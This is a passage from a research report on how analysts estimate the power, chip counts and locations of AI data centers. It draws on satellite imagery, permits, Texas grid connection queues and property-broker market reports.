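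Companies may also install equipment that their permits don't cover. The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines at the first Colossus site in Memphis, but photographs taken from an airplane in spring 2025 showed 35. By October 2025, after public complaints, a satellite image showed 12.

### Six estimates for Abilene

Epoch AI had six sources on Stargate Abilene's power, enough to compare several methods. Some reported capacity directly, while others relied on the cooling equipment or the number of chips. They gave between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value, so the estimates ranged from 5% below the chosen figure to 29% above it.

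At the usual ratio of 1.4 between facility power and IT power, 147 MW of facility power means 105 MW of IT power. The database had projected 843 MW for the eight buildings, or just over 105 MW each. Oracle provided a good check on this estimate in September 2026, when it reported 618 MW for six buildings, or 103 MW each. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows that the projected total then fell to 824 MW, a change of 2%.

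This is encouraging, but Abilene is unusually well documented because its developer published power figures and the owner of its chips reports to investors. Researchers have much less to compare at a site with one usable image and no permits online. Permit records vary by local government within the United States, and even more abroad.

### Plans and forecasts

Permits are also among the best evidence of what a company intends to build, but those plans can change. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (November 2025) projected that Fairwater Wisconsin would use 3.3 GW by late 2027, when its fourth building was due to open. Epoch AI marked the estimate as more speculative than most. By May 2026, earthworks for a new design with nine more buildings had replaced those for the original one. The current projection, for 11 buildings in May 2028, works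 out to about 2.7 GW of facility power.

At launch, Epoch AI also forecast that five sites would each pass 1 GW of facility power in 2026. It expected Abilene to do so in July, but the site passed 1 GW only in November, with its last two buildings. It expected Prometheus to pass 1 GW in May and Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia, now called Fairwater Atlanta, in March. In late November, their IT power still corresponded to only about 810 MW and 760 MW of facility power, respectively, at a peak PUE of 1.2. Construction delays do not explain all of this shortfall, because Epoch AI had removed several buildings from its estimate for Prometheus. Its forecast was much closer for the first building at Fairwater Wisconsin, which it expected to open in March 2026 and which opened on April 16.

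### From megawatts to chips

When a company has disclosed how many chips a site holds, and of what type, Epoch AI can calculate both power and compute directly. It trusts the resulting power estimate more than one from cooling equipment. Usually it has to work in the other direction:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

For chips from makers other than Nvidia, Epoch AI uses the combined overhead of GB200 hardware, 1.74. For example, it lists 125,600 of Google's TPU v7 chips at Anthropic's Lake Mariner site, which has 210 MW of IT power. That is 1.67 kW of IT power per chip, and dividing by 1.74 gives about 0.96 kW for the chip alone. Each chip counts as 2.33 H100e, so the site has 293,000 H100e.

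The chip type is hard to determine because satellite images don't show it. Epoch AI infers it from who owns the chips and what that company was buying at the time, assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and use. For example, it assigns a mix of TPU v6e and v7 to a Google building that opens in early 2026, and Nvidia B200s to a Microsoft building from the second quarter of 2025. Some of the ownership estimates come from Epoch AI's own work on data centers, so it uses only the parts that don't depend on that work, to avoid circular reasoning.

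A building's design can occasionally suggest which chips it holds. At Abilene, the later buildings have the same design as the first ones but slightly larger chillers. Epoch AI took this as a sign that they hold the same number of servers, each using a little more power, which is consistent with the newer B300 GPU. The database marks every chip type and count as a company disclosure or an estimate, and the B300s at Abilene are an estimate.

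A site's estimated compute depends heavily on which chip is assumed. In Epoch AI's timeline, all five existing and expected buildings at Google Omaha have the same IT power, but the last is projected to hold ten times as much compute as the first.

| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power | AI compute added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 H100e |
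| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 H100e |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 H100e |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 H100e |

The fifth building would have about 5,100 H100e per megawatt, more than three times the density at Lake Mariner. The projection must therefore be based on chips that provide much more compute per megawatt than the TPU v7, the newest chip listed in the Omaha entry. It is also uncertain whether the last two buildings will be built. In May 2026 their sites were empty cleared land, and Epoch AI expects buildings there because there is room.

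Compute estimates also differ for existing buildings. Omaha's second building and Council Bluffs' first have the same owner, IT power and estimated opening date (November 19, 2024), but Epoch AI estimates 48,000 H100e for one and 68,000 for the other. It updated the two entries a month apart, so the assumed mix of chips may have changed. A site's compute is less certain than its power, and the factor of 1.4 applies only to power.

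Estimates of a site's compute can change substantially when the assumed chips change, even if the power estimate stays about the same. According to the change log, Epoch AI cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e on November 6, 2026, but its power estimate only fell from 199 to 197 MW. It had replaced most of the Huawei 910C chips in the estimate with a mix that included an older Huawei chip and Nvidia's H20. A week earlier, it had cut the projected compute of a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, by 39% after replacing some of Nvidia's future Rubin chips in its projection with B300s.

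Epoch AI calculates the capital costs in the database by multiplying IT power by a fixed $38 billion per gigawatt, whatever the chips, so the costs can't serve as an independent check on these capacity estimates.

### What the images can't show

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because chip types, chip numbers and power use are hard to extract from them. The federation's guide agrees that ordinary images can't show chips, but says they are good enough for broad estimates of capacity. It also suggests using pictures taken before the roof goes on, which can show the floor layout and perhaps how many rows of racks will fit.

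Satellite images don't show the tenant either. Of the 248 chip records in Epoch AI's database, 65% name a user. In late October 2026, Epoch AI changed the chip owner at one Chinese site from VNET to ByteDance, labeling the change "speculative", and named Meta as the speculative owner and user at Cedar Rapids. Such changes can reassign a large amount of compute from one company to another on a map without changing its location.

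Data centers below 100 MW are also harder to identify because they attract less news and may occupy existing buildings in cities, with none of the distinctive equipment. Together, they could hold a significant amount of AI compute.

### Commercial tracking

The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a much larger dataset, the *Datacenter Industry Model*, to cloud companies, chip suppliers and investors. The spreadsheet, updated quarterly, covers more than 6,000 facilities, including ones that don't specialize in AI. The firm draws on property records, permits and freedom of information requests, and uses computer vision to read satellite images faster. Outsiders can't check most of the individual estimates, whereas Epoch AI publishes its calculations for each site.

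SemiAnalysis has described a few cases publicly. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) tracked progress at a New Jersey data center for the cloud company Nebius by its cooling equipment. The developer had promised 100 MW by the end of 2025, but an image from December 15 showed workers still installing the second batch of chillers, which meant only about 25 MW was running. At a site in Denton, Texas, several buildings had no chillers in late October 2025, so SemiAnalysis told clients that the developer would miss its year-end target.

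Permits led to a similar conclusion about Oracle's planned campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. The project needed two on-site gas plants, and the developer asked to limit each plant's nitrogen oxide emissions to just under 250 tons a year, the level at which stricter regulation applies. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. The company withdrew the turbine applications in April 2026 and applied to use fuel cells instead, but the gas pipeline also had problems. SemiAnalysis moved its estimate for first power to 2029, although Oracle had told investors in June to expect delivery in the first half of 2027.

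The same article disputes a widely repeated claim that half of the US capacity due in 2026 faces delay or cancellation. The claim rests on an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that only about 5 GW of an expected 12 GW was under construction. Using its image-based model, SemiAnalysis says more than 5 GW is under construction at the two largest hyperscalers alone. Construction is visible from above, so images should be better evidence than a list of announcements. But SemiAnalysis is also promoting its own product. It cites as evidence of accuracy that its forecasts for the end of 2026 had changed by less than 5% in six months, but this shows only that the forecasts were stable.

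### Heat, exhaust gas and automated detection

Thermal images could help show whether a finished building is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips and their cooling run constantly. It rates the technique as highly feasible within a year.

Public demonstrations of thermal imaging are still modest. Friedland (2025), in a university poster, explored Landsat 8 thermal data for a data center in Atlanta. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) released a sharper, 3.5-meter resolution thermal image of a site in Rockdale, Texas. The image shows heat from the cooling systems and substations. But the site is a bitcoin mine, and *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* gives its electricity demand as 700 MW. Heat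 can show that a large computing site is active, but bitcoin machines and AI chips both produce it. SatVu launched another thermal satellite in March 2026.

Another approach is to detect the exhaust from on-site power plants. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used NASA's TEMPO instrument, which scans the contiguous United States every hour, to measure nitrogen oxides from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2. The plant is about 1.5 km from the data center, and each TEMPO pixel covers 2 by 4.5 km, so the instrument can't distinguish individual buildings. It also can't detect a data center that takes all its power from the grid.

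Automated searches for AI data centers are at an early stage. The Federation of American Scientists calls automated detection in images mostly conceptual, because a model would need many training images and would have to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings. SemiAnalysis has a model trained on hundreds of thousands of satellite images, but its product description doesn't include rates of missed sites or false alarms. Xie and colleagues automated part of their search for AI sites using facility records instead of images. Their software learned from data centers with public evidence of AI use and looked for others with similar infrastructure. They describe the result as a way to narrow down candidates, since a data center without public evidence of AI use may still run AI workloads.

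## What do grid connection queues show about where compute will go?

Developers usually ask a utility for power before they clear the land, so connection requests can reveal a planned data center months or years before satellite images do. But requests are much weaker evidence than construction. In Texas, developers have requested more than five times as much power as the state's main grid has ever delivered at once, while the large sites already running account for only about 1% of the requested power.

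### How a data center gets connected

A developer usually starts by contacting the local utility that owns the power lines, giving a location, an amount of power and a start date. The utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load and what upgrades they would need. The developer then puts down a deposit or other financial security and signs an agreement on who pays for the work. After the utility has built and tested the connection, the site may start drawing power, a step called energization. Many sites then take years to reach full demand.

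Joining a grid connection queue can cost almost nothing. In Texas, companies only had to fill out an information form, according to *Texas grid regulator to consider new rules for data centers* (Cobler, 2026).

The later steps are harder. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, reviews loads of 75 MW or more. Developers must supply a dynamic model that simulates how a site's equipment responds to disturbances such as a dip in voltage. A large data center that disconnects suddenly to protect its computers can unbalance the grid. In June 2026, ERCOT reported that four groups of large loads could together drop more than 3.2 GW in a disturbance, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. Only about 18% of the first 290 dynamic models were acceptable on first review, according to an August presentation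 by ERCOT (2026). A large load must also go through a quarterly grid stability study before it can draw power from the grid.

### Who holds the list, and what the public can see

Local utilities receive the applications, and ERCOT compiles the ones for large loads. Its information is less current for sites between 25 and 75 MW, which the utilities connect through their own processes. In August 2026, ERCOT had to ask the utilities to update an April list of 157 data centers and cryptocurrency mines in that range, totaling about 8.8 GW.

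ERCOT publishes totals by stage and project type but generally doesn't name the projects. In September it sent each project's provisional classification to the utility concerned, according to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026). Developers have commercial reasons to want their projects to stay unnamed. A landowner who learns that a hyperscaler is buying can raise the price, and a rival who learns the exact site can request power from the same substation.

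Companies sometimes disclose their own place in the queue. Core Scientific, a data center company that started in bitcoin mining, has done so for its site at Pecos, in west Texas. The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific Gets Conditional ERCOT Status for 1 GW at Texas Sites* reports that 300 MW there is already connected and that the company is seeking another 300 MW, so only half of the 600 MW total would be future growth.

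Otherwise, the best public clue to location is often the utility's service area. CenterPoint, which serves the Houston area, expected 14 GW of projects on its lines to qualify for ERCOT's new study (Walton, 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*). AEP Texas, which covers much of the south and west of the state, reported 41 GW of contracted additions through 2030, of which 88% were data centers, including cryptocurrency mines. These figures narrow the location to a region but don't identify a county or campus.

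A utility contract doesn't mean that ERCOT has cleared the project either. AEP Texas's contracted load was larger than the roughly 31 GW that had passed ERCOT's study review statewide as of April 2026.

### The Texas queue

Texas's large-load queue has grown too fast for most of its projects to have been built. It grew by 270% in 2025, reaching about 226 GW in December, and data centers made up 73% of that (Wang, 2025, *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth*). By June 2026 it had reached 438 GW, almost 90% of it data centers (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*).

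In August, Governor Greg Abbott put the queue at about 474 GW. *ERCOT Update*, a July presentation by ERCOT's chief executive (Vegas, 2026), gives the same figure and dates it to June. Another chart in the presentation, with data from July 28, adds up to 498 GW.

The 474 GW queue is more than five times the highest demand recorded on the ERCOT grid, which was 85.5 GW in August 2023, as of a June 2026 report. That record may since have been broken. Weekly average peaks all exceeded a record from 2023 over six weeks from late July 2026, according to *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi, 2026). The queue would still be more than five times the record unless the new peak were 94.8 GW or higher.

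ERCOT's report for April 2026 shows that little of the queue was close to operating. Of the 445.8 GW total, 321 GW had no studies submitted to ERCOT, 93.7 GW was under review, 22 GW had met the requirements that follow the review, 3.2 GW had approval to energize but was not yet running, and 5.9 GW was already running. The 5.9 GW isn't all AI compute, because ERCOT's large loads also include cryptocurrency mines and factories.

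### Batch Zero

ERCOT designed its old process for a queue of 40 to 50 projects, but it received 225 new requests in 2025. It studied them one at a time, and a study could be out of date almost as soon as it was finished because another project nearby had joined the queue. On June 18, 2026, the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved a replacement called Batch Zero, in which ERCOT studies qualifying large loads together.

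ERCOT sorts the projects into three classes. It treats "base load" as already part of the system. Projects classed as "studied" or "allocated" load compete for the remaining capacity, and ERCOT assigns each one a number of megawatts for each year from 2028 to 2032. Projects in the third class don't qualify and have to wait for a later study.

The rules require developers to show that they control the site and to disclose any substantially similar requests. Those who claim base-load status for an unbuilt project may also have to attest that they have ordered equipment with long delivery times, signed construction contracts and confirmed who will use the power. A project that ERCOT moves from base to studied load needs financial security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for 1 GW. That should deter someone who has only an option on land, but it is a small sum for a hyperscaler, well under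 1% of what Epoch AI assumes a 1 GW site costs.

Vegas's July presentation gives the preliminary results. The average sizes here come from dividing the load by the number of projects.

| Status on July 28, 2026 | Projects | Requested load | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 GW | 430 MW |
| Eligible, class undecided | 49 | 25 GW | 510 MW |
| Eligible as allocated load | 127 | 114 GW | 900 MW |
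| Excluded, no dynamic model | 47 | 20 GW | 430 MW |
| Excluded, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 GW | 870 MW |

About 205 GW, or 41% of the total, was therefore eligible. Projects without a qualifying study were on average about twice as large as those eligible as base load. Newer projects may be larger, but developers may also request more capacity when a request costs them little.

More projects passed this first check than at least one outside forecast had predicted. In June, the energy data company Enverus estimated that 55 projects totaling 21.7 GW would enter Batch Zero (Haubert 2026, *ERCOT Large Load*). ERCOT found 326 eligible projects with more than nine times as much load. Enverus may have expected stricter checks, and ERCOT had not yet verified the developers' claims.

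### The governor's audit

On August 3, 2026, Abbott ordered an audit of data centers in the connection process before any more could advance. He asked about their ownership, power needs, public subsidies, water use, on-site generation and effects on nearby communities. ERCOT stopped approving the energization of data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. The pause held up 17 loads that had completed every other step. Together they would eventually need 6.6 GW, more than all the large loads running in April.

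ERCOT's plan for the audit has two parts. The first checks whether large loads in Batch Zero meet the entry rules. ERCOT can ask for purchase orders, leases and contracts, and may inspect sites that are due to energize before April 2027. The second is a survey on community effects, which also covers data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 25 to 75 MW. The survey will go to more than 400 facilities, according to Weber (2026) in *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*. This plan is narrower than the audit of every data center request in the queue that Patel (2026) describes in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*.

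Neither part covers the 315 projects without a qualifying study, which account for more than half of the requested load. The audit could therefore show how many of the better-prepared projects are real, but not the failure rate for the whole queue.

ERCOT plans to file both reports on December 10, 2026, a week before the commission meets to discuss them, so the results are not yet known. It has said it will disqualify large loads that fail verification or don't respond. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center load (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). ERCOT has also conceded that it won't finish the Batch Zero study by the original deadline of April 9, 2027, according to the trade publication Utility Dive.

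During the pause, a satellite image of a finished building with its cooling installed was also weaker evidence than usual of running chips at a new Texas site that depends on the grid. Epoch AI's estimated start date for the last two buildings at Stargate Abilene falls during the pause, which is possible because the campus already had grid power and its own turbines.

### Why requests exceed what gets built

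A developer that hasn't chosen a site can file for the same project in several places and keep whichever connection comes first. Each utility receives a separate request, and a regional total includes them all. The rule that developers must disclose similar requests should let ERCOT find some of these duplicates within Texas, but a project filed in both Texas and Ohio would still appear in both states' totals.

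Other requests come from speculators who hope to sell a site and its place in the queue to someone who can finance and build a data center. Matthew Boms, who heads a Texas energy business group, told Cobler that many requests will never lead to a data center but that ERCOT has no exact number.

Even a real project can inflate the total, because developers often request power for the final size of a campus. For example, the 6.6 GW for the 17 paused loads is their peak demand after about five years of growth. If a developer cancels a later phase, that power stays in the queue until someone amends the request.

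Public data doesn't give a reliable completion rate. Dividing the 5.9 GW running in April by the 445.8 GW total gives 1.3%, but most of the requests were too recent to have produced a working data center. To calculate a proper rate, researchers would need to track all the requests from one year and record how many megawatts were running several years later.

The Batch Zero deadline gives limited evidence of how many projects drop out. Of the 373 projects that already had a qualifying study, 47 (13% of the projects and 9% of their load) were excluded because they had not submitted a dynamic model by July 10. Some of the 47 may be real projects that simply missed the deadline.

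The stability studies give a better idea of what could connect soon. Besides the 17 paused loads, ERCOT expected six loads with about 2 GW to energize in early 2027 and listed another 17 with 6.9 GW that could follow in the second quarter. All 40 loads, including the paused ones, total 15.4 GW, about 3% of the queue.

### From requests to expected load

Grid planners need a forecast even when they don't trust the connection requests. ERCOT's preliminary forecast in April 2026 put demand at 367.8 GW in 2032, with more than 250 GW from large loads. ERCOT says such forecasts are wrong because so many data centers request connections prematurely. By late July, it expected demand to double by 2032, according to Cobler (2026), in *ERCOT*. Doubling the 2023 demand record gives about 171 GW, less than half of the April forecast.

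Planners can discount requests by a "realization rate", the share of expected load that appeared in the past. In its 2025 forecast, ERCOT cut planned data center load to about half of what developers had requested, based on how much power existing data centers had used. In 2026 it considered a rate based on whether large computing sites had energized as expected, but instead recommended planning for the loads that qualify for Batch Zero. This approach uses evidence about each project rather than a guess about the average one, although a qualified project can still fail.

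The following example uses the July 28 requests to roughly estimate data center load in 2032. It first subtracts from base load the 5.9 GW already running in April, assuming it all belongs to that class. The chances of completion are also assumptions, chosen only to show how the calculation works.

| Class | Requested and not yet running | Assumed chance of completion by 2032 | Expected load |
|---|---|---|---|
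| Base load | 59 GW | 70% | 41 GW |
| Class undecided | 25 GW | 50% | 13 GW |
| Allocated load | 114 GW | 30% | 34 GW |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 294 GW | 0% | 0 GW |
| Total | 492 GW | | 88 GW |

About 90% of Batch Zero projects are data centers, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. If they also make up 90% of the load, the expected total falls to 79 GW. If they use half of the power they requested, as in ERCOT's 2025 forecast, it falls to about 40 GW, or 8% of the original requests.

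The result depends heavily on the assumed chances. Raising those for the three eligible classes by 20 percentage points gives 57 GW, and lowering them by 20 points gives 22 GW. The zero for excluded projects is probably too low, since ERCOT plans to start another batch around June 2027. The factor of one-half is uncertain because it comes from older data centers, and AI sites may use more of what they request. Even the high estimate is far below the requested total, but 40 GW would be nearly half of the grid's 2023 record for peak demand. Some of it would serve ordinary cloud computing rather than AI.

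### PJM, Virginia and Ireland

In PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, local utilities handle requests from large loads. They submit the additions they expect to PJM, which reviews them for its annual forecast. In its January 2025 forecast, PJM expected peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW of that growth. Because the utilities and PJM have both already assessed the requests behind this forecast, comparing it directly with the 474 GW of raw requests in Texas would make PJM's expected growth look much too small.

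Dominion Energy, the main utility in Virginia and a member of PJM, reports data center load at three stages of contracting. A customer first authorizes engineering work on a substation, then authorizes construction, and finally signs an electric service agreement. The total across the three stages rose from about 21 GW in July 2024 to 40 GW in December 2024 and 47 GW in September 2025. The total excludes casual inquiries, but an engineering authorization is a much weaker commitment than a service agreement.

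Grid policy can shape a queue, as it has in Ireland. In 2021 the Irish regulator told grid companies to consider whether a proposed data center was in an area where the grid was constrained and whether it could provide its own generation. The grid operator EirGrid then indicated that Dublin was unlikely to get new data center connections before 2028, so a lack of new connections there was poor evidence that companies had lost interest in the city. In December 2025, the regulator adopted a policy requiring new data centers to provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the power they request.

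US federal bodies have started seeking more consistent treatment of large loads. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, issued an alert on connecting them in September 2025. Grid planners and operators had to respond by early January 2026, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Update*. In October 2025, the US energy secretary directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to consider standard rules for connecting loads above 20 MW to the interstate transmission system. That threshold would cover many sites too small for ERCOT's large-load process, but the commission has little authority over the ERCOT grid, which lies entirely within Texas.

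### Sites that never join the queue

The developer of a data center that generates all its own power may never apply for a grid connection. In Texas, sites with no link to the grid generally fall outside ERCOT's process, though they may still have to register with the state regulator, according to the American Public Power Association. Satellite images or gas turbine permits may be the only public evidence of such a site.

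Sites that generate some of their own power may appear in the queue at less than their full size. The developer of a 1 GW campus with 400 MW of permanent on-site generation might request only 600 MW from the grid. Another developer with the same setup might request the full 1 GW as backup, so analysts can't correct for on-site power by adding the same percentage to every project.

Connection queues can miss smaller sites because some only list projects above a size threshold. A 70 MW data center is too small for ERCOT's large-load queue, but with the same chips and overhead as Stargate Abilene, it could hold about 60,000 H100e. Queues can also miss growth at existing sites, where a developer could use spare grid capacity or replace old chips with faster ones without requesting more power.

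Grid boundaries also don't always match state borders. Meta is building a data center in El Paso, which is on the western US grid, so a map of planned compute in Texas that relied on ERCOT's queue would omit it.

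## What do market reports and facility directories count, and how are AI sites picked out?

Connection requests show what developers hope to build. Property brokers and research firms also track existing data centers, and they cover far more of them than Epoch AI's database does. But their figures describe the property market and measure all data centers in megawatts, whether they hold AI chips or email servers. Anyone who wants only the AI sites has to pick them out of the longer list, which is difficult because most operators don't say what runs inside a building.

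### What each firm counts

CBRE, JLL and Cushman & Wakefield are commercial property companies that advise landlords, tenants and investors. Each publishes data center capacity figures twice a year, but their figures don't all cover the same buildings.

CBRE has the narrowest count. Its *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) counts 10.9 GW in mid-2026 across eight "primary" markets, including Northern Virginia, Atlanta and Dallas-Fort Worth. The tables in CBRE's full report are labeled "wholesale", meaning space that landlords rent out in large blocks. That market excludes data centers that hyperscalers own and occupy.

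JLL also counted only rented space until early 2026, and its *North America Data Center Report* (2025) gave a total of 15.5 GW for mid-2025. The next edition, *North America Data Center Report* (Batson, 2026), added hyperscalers' own buildings and more than 40 new markets. Its total for the end of 2025 was 39 GW, of which hyperscalers owned 20 GW. The Pacific Northwest's total rose from 1,045 MW to 4,120 MW in six months, almost certainly because of the new definition. A count of rented space would miss about three-quarters of the market in Columbus, Ohio, where hyperscalers own 2,622 of the 3,541 MW, and would also miss Amazon's own campus at New Carlisle.

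Cushman & Wakefield's *Americas Data Center Update* (2026) counts 50.3 GW of capacity operating in North and South America in mid-2026, 94% of it in the United States. The firm treats Virginia as one market, while JLL splits the state into north and south.

Synergy Research Group, now part of TechInsights, counts only the data centers of 21 large cloud and internet companies. TechInsights' *US Hyperscalers Now Drive 15 of the World’s Top 20 Datacenter Markets* gives each market's share of these companies' capacity rather than its megawatts. In early 2026, Northern Virginia and Greater Beijing together had 17% of that capacity. The report ranks whole states such as Oregon and Iowa alongside metropolitan areas such as Dallas-Fort Worth, so a market's position depends partly on how Synergy draws its boundaries.

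### Northern Virginia in two counts

JLL counts Northern Virginia as the largest data center market in the world, and both JLL and CBRE report on it regularly. CBRE's figures come from GlobeSt's *US Data Center Capacity Reaches Record Levels But More Still Needed* (2025), CBRE's *Northern Virginia Extends Lead as Largest U.S. Data Center Market in 2025* (2026) and CBRE's mid-2026 report. JLL's latest figure comes from Steele's *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (2026).

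| Northern Virginia, existing capacity | Mid-2025 | End of 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRE | 3,480 MW | 4,040 MW | 4,497 MW |
| JLL | 5,574 MW | 6,315 MW | nearly 7,000 MW |
| JLL's figure above CBRE's by | 60% | 56% | about 55% |

JLL's figure was already 60% higher than CBRE's before JLL added hyperscalers' own buildings at the end of 2025, so the gap can't be explained just by CBRE leaving those buildings out. JLL's *Data center availability crisis deepens as vacancy hits historic low* (2025) shows that the earlier figure was for colocation.

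Adding the owned buildings also changed JLL's Northern Virginia figure surprisingly little. It rose by 741 MW in the second half of 2025, while CBRE's rose by 560 MW with no change of definition. If the rented market grew equally in both counts, hyperscalers' own buildings added only about 180 MW, compared with 2,622 MW in Columbus. JLL may already have been counting many of Northern Virginia's hyperscale buildings as rented space. Its leased category includes whole buildings let to a single company, which CBRE may treat differently. JLL also quotes rents for spaces under 250 kW, the smallest size in CBRE's price tables, so it may include more small tenants. Neither firm lists the buildings behind its total, so there is no way to tell how much each of these causes contributes to the gap.

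Counts that include company-owned buildings can also disagree. Knight Frank's *Data Centres*, a forecast from a British property firm, covers rented and self-built capacity worldwide. It puts Ashburn, the town at the center of the Northern Virginia market, at 5,389 MW in 2025, 15% below JLL's figure for the end of that year. It puts Columbus at 1,570 MW, less than half of JLL's 3,541 MW.

### Under construction and planned

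The firms differ even more on construction. In mid-2026, CBRE counted 7.5 GW under construction in its eight markets, Cushman & Wakefield counted 37.7 GW in the Americas, and JLL counted 66 GW in North America alone. Hyperscalers were building 28 GW of JLL's total for themselves. The other 38 GW nearly matches Cushman & Wakefield's total, but this may be a coincidence. The match would make sense if Cushman & Wakefield counted only colocation (rented space). However, Cushman & Wakefield (2026) reported a separate leasing rate for colocation six months earlier, which suggests that its total covers more. A firm that counts every phase of a campus from the day work starts will also get a much higher total than one that counts only the buildings going up.

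Headline figures can also include unfinished buildings. Steele ranks Texas first with 26 GW and Virginia second with 13 GW, but both figures include capacity under construction. At the end of 2025, JLL's four Texas markets had about 4.5 GW of existing capacity and its two Virginia markets had 8.3 GW.

Cushman & Wakefield counts 285 GW of planned capacity in the Americas, nearly six times what is operating. The firm also ranks markets by how attractive they are for development. Its *Dallas, Texas Ranked No. 1 Primary Data Market in the World* scores 107 markets on 24 variables, such as available land and the time it takes to get power, so Dallas can rank first without having the most capacity.

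### Commercial interests

CBRE and JLL earn fees from leasing, selling and financing data centers, and both manage money for property investors. They gain when clients believe demand will last. Batson, for example, says a 1% vacancy rate "challenges bubble concerns". This interest is more likely to affect the commentary than the figures for existing capacity, because landlords and tenants in the same market could spot a large error. Brokers also see leases that never become public.

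Outsiders still have to take the totals on trust. JLL says in a disclaimer that it has not independently verified its sources. CBRE's August 2026 press release put the supply in its eight markets at 10.9 "megawatts", a thousandth of the correct figure, though readers can catch the mistake from the table below it. Synergy, like SemiAnalysis, sells its detailed data to subscribers.

None of the brokers' totals separates AI from other computing, but JLL divides tenant demand by type of company. AI companies account for 7% of demand in 2026 and "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips, for 11%. Their combined 18% is a poor estimate of AI's share because hyperscalers account for another 59% and use their space for both AI and ordinary cloud services.

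SemiAnalysis does try to separate AI capacity from the rest. *Data Centers 2026*, from the newsletter Data Center Richness (2026), cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that Google's sites around Columbus have more than 1 GW of capacity, about 500 MW of it for AI. SemiAnalysis also groups campuses that can train a model together, so two Google clusters, in and around Omaha and Columbus, top its list of the largest AI sites. New Carlisle is fourth on that list, although Epoch AI expected it to be the first single campus to reach 1 GW.

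### Why a count of buildings says little about AI

Commercial directories list individual facilities, mainly for customers and investors comparing locations. Data Center Map has published its listings as a map since 2007, and Baxtel's database has more than 8,000 sites worldwide. Researchers use these directories because no government publishes an equivalent list.

*Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study built on a directory. It combines Baxtel's proprietary data with information from public web pages, and one coauthor works at Baxtel. The researchers checked locations against OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers edit, and left out cryptocurrency mines. They counted 2,132 data centers that operated between September 2023 and August 2024. Virginia had the most, with 301, followed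 by California with 248 and Texas with 221, and these three states together had 36% of the total.

The team found power capacities for 1,795 of the sites and estimated the other 337 with a statistical model that used features such as floor area and location. It then assumed that every site ran at 75% of capacity all year. Dividing each state's annual electricity use by 75% of the hours in a year, and then by its number of data centers, gives the average power capacity of a data center in that state.

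| State | Data centers | Electricity use per year | Average capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 301 | 52.2 TWh | 26 MW |
| California | 248 | 11.5 TWh | 7 MW |
| Texas | 221 | 18.9 TWh | 13 MW |
| Oregon | 86 | 15.3 TWh | 27 MW |
| Iowa | 22 | 7.5 TWh | 52 MW |

California has eleven times as many data centers as Iowa, but they use only about one and a half times as much electricity. The median site in the dataset had a capacity of 4.5 MW. New Carlisle now has 1,037 MW, about 230 times as much. The study has "Artificial Intelligence Era" in its title but doesn't identify which buildings ran AI, and it ends before most of the largest AI campuses opened.

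Power capacity helps identify AI data centers, but it isn't enough on its own. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 10,000 H100e would draw about 10 MW. It cites a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Cryptocurrency mines also look like AI data centers to a utility. The United States has at least 137 of these mines, with a combined capacity of about 10.3 GW and individual sites of up to 500 MW.

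Some directories now label AI sites themselves. The data company Aterio records each data center's primary use, with AI as one category. *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026) uses this label to study AI's effects on the power system, and treats a utility's whole service area as exposed to AI if it contains at least one AI data center. One wrong label could put an entire utility in the wrong group. Richardson and colleagues instead relied on the wording of news and announcements to record whether a project was for AI, but those sources don't use the term consistently.

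Commercial data also limits what researchers can share. *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) comes with public code, but its addresses and coordinates remain private because they are commercially sensitive. Other researchers can run the code on invented or licensed data, but that doesn't let them check whether a particular building belongs in the study.

### An inventory that separates AI sites

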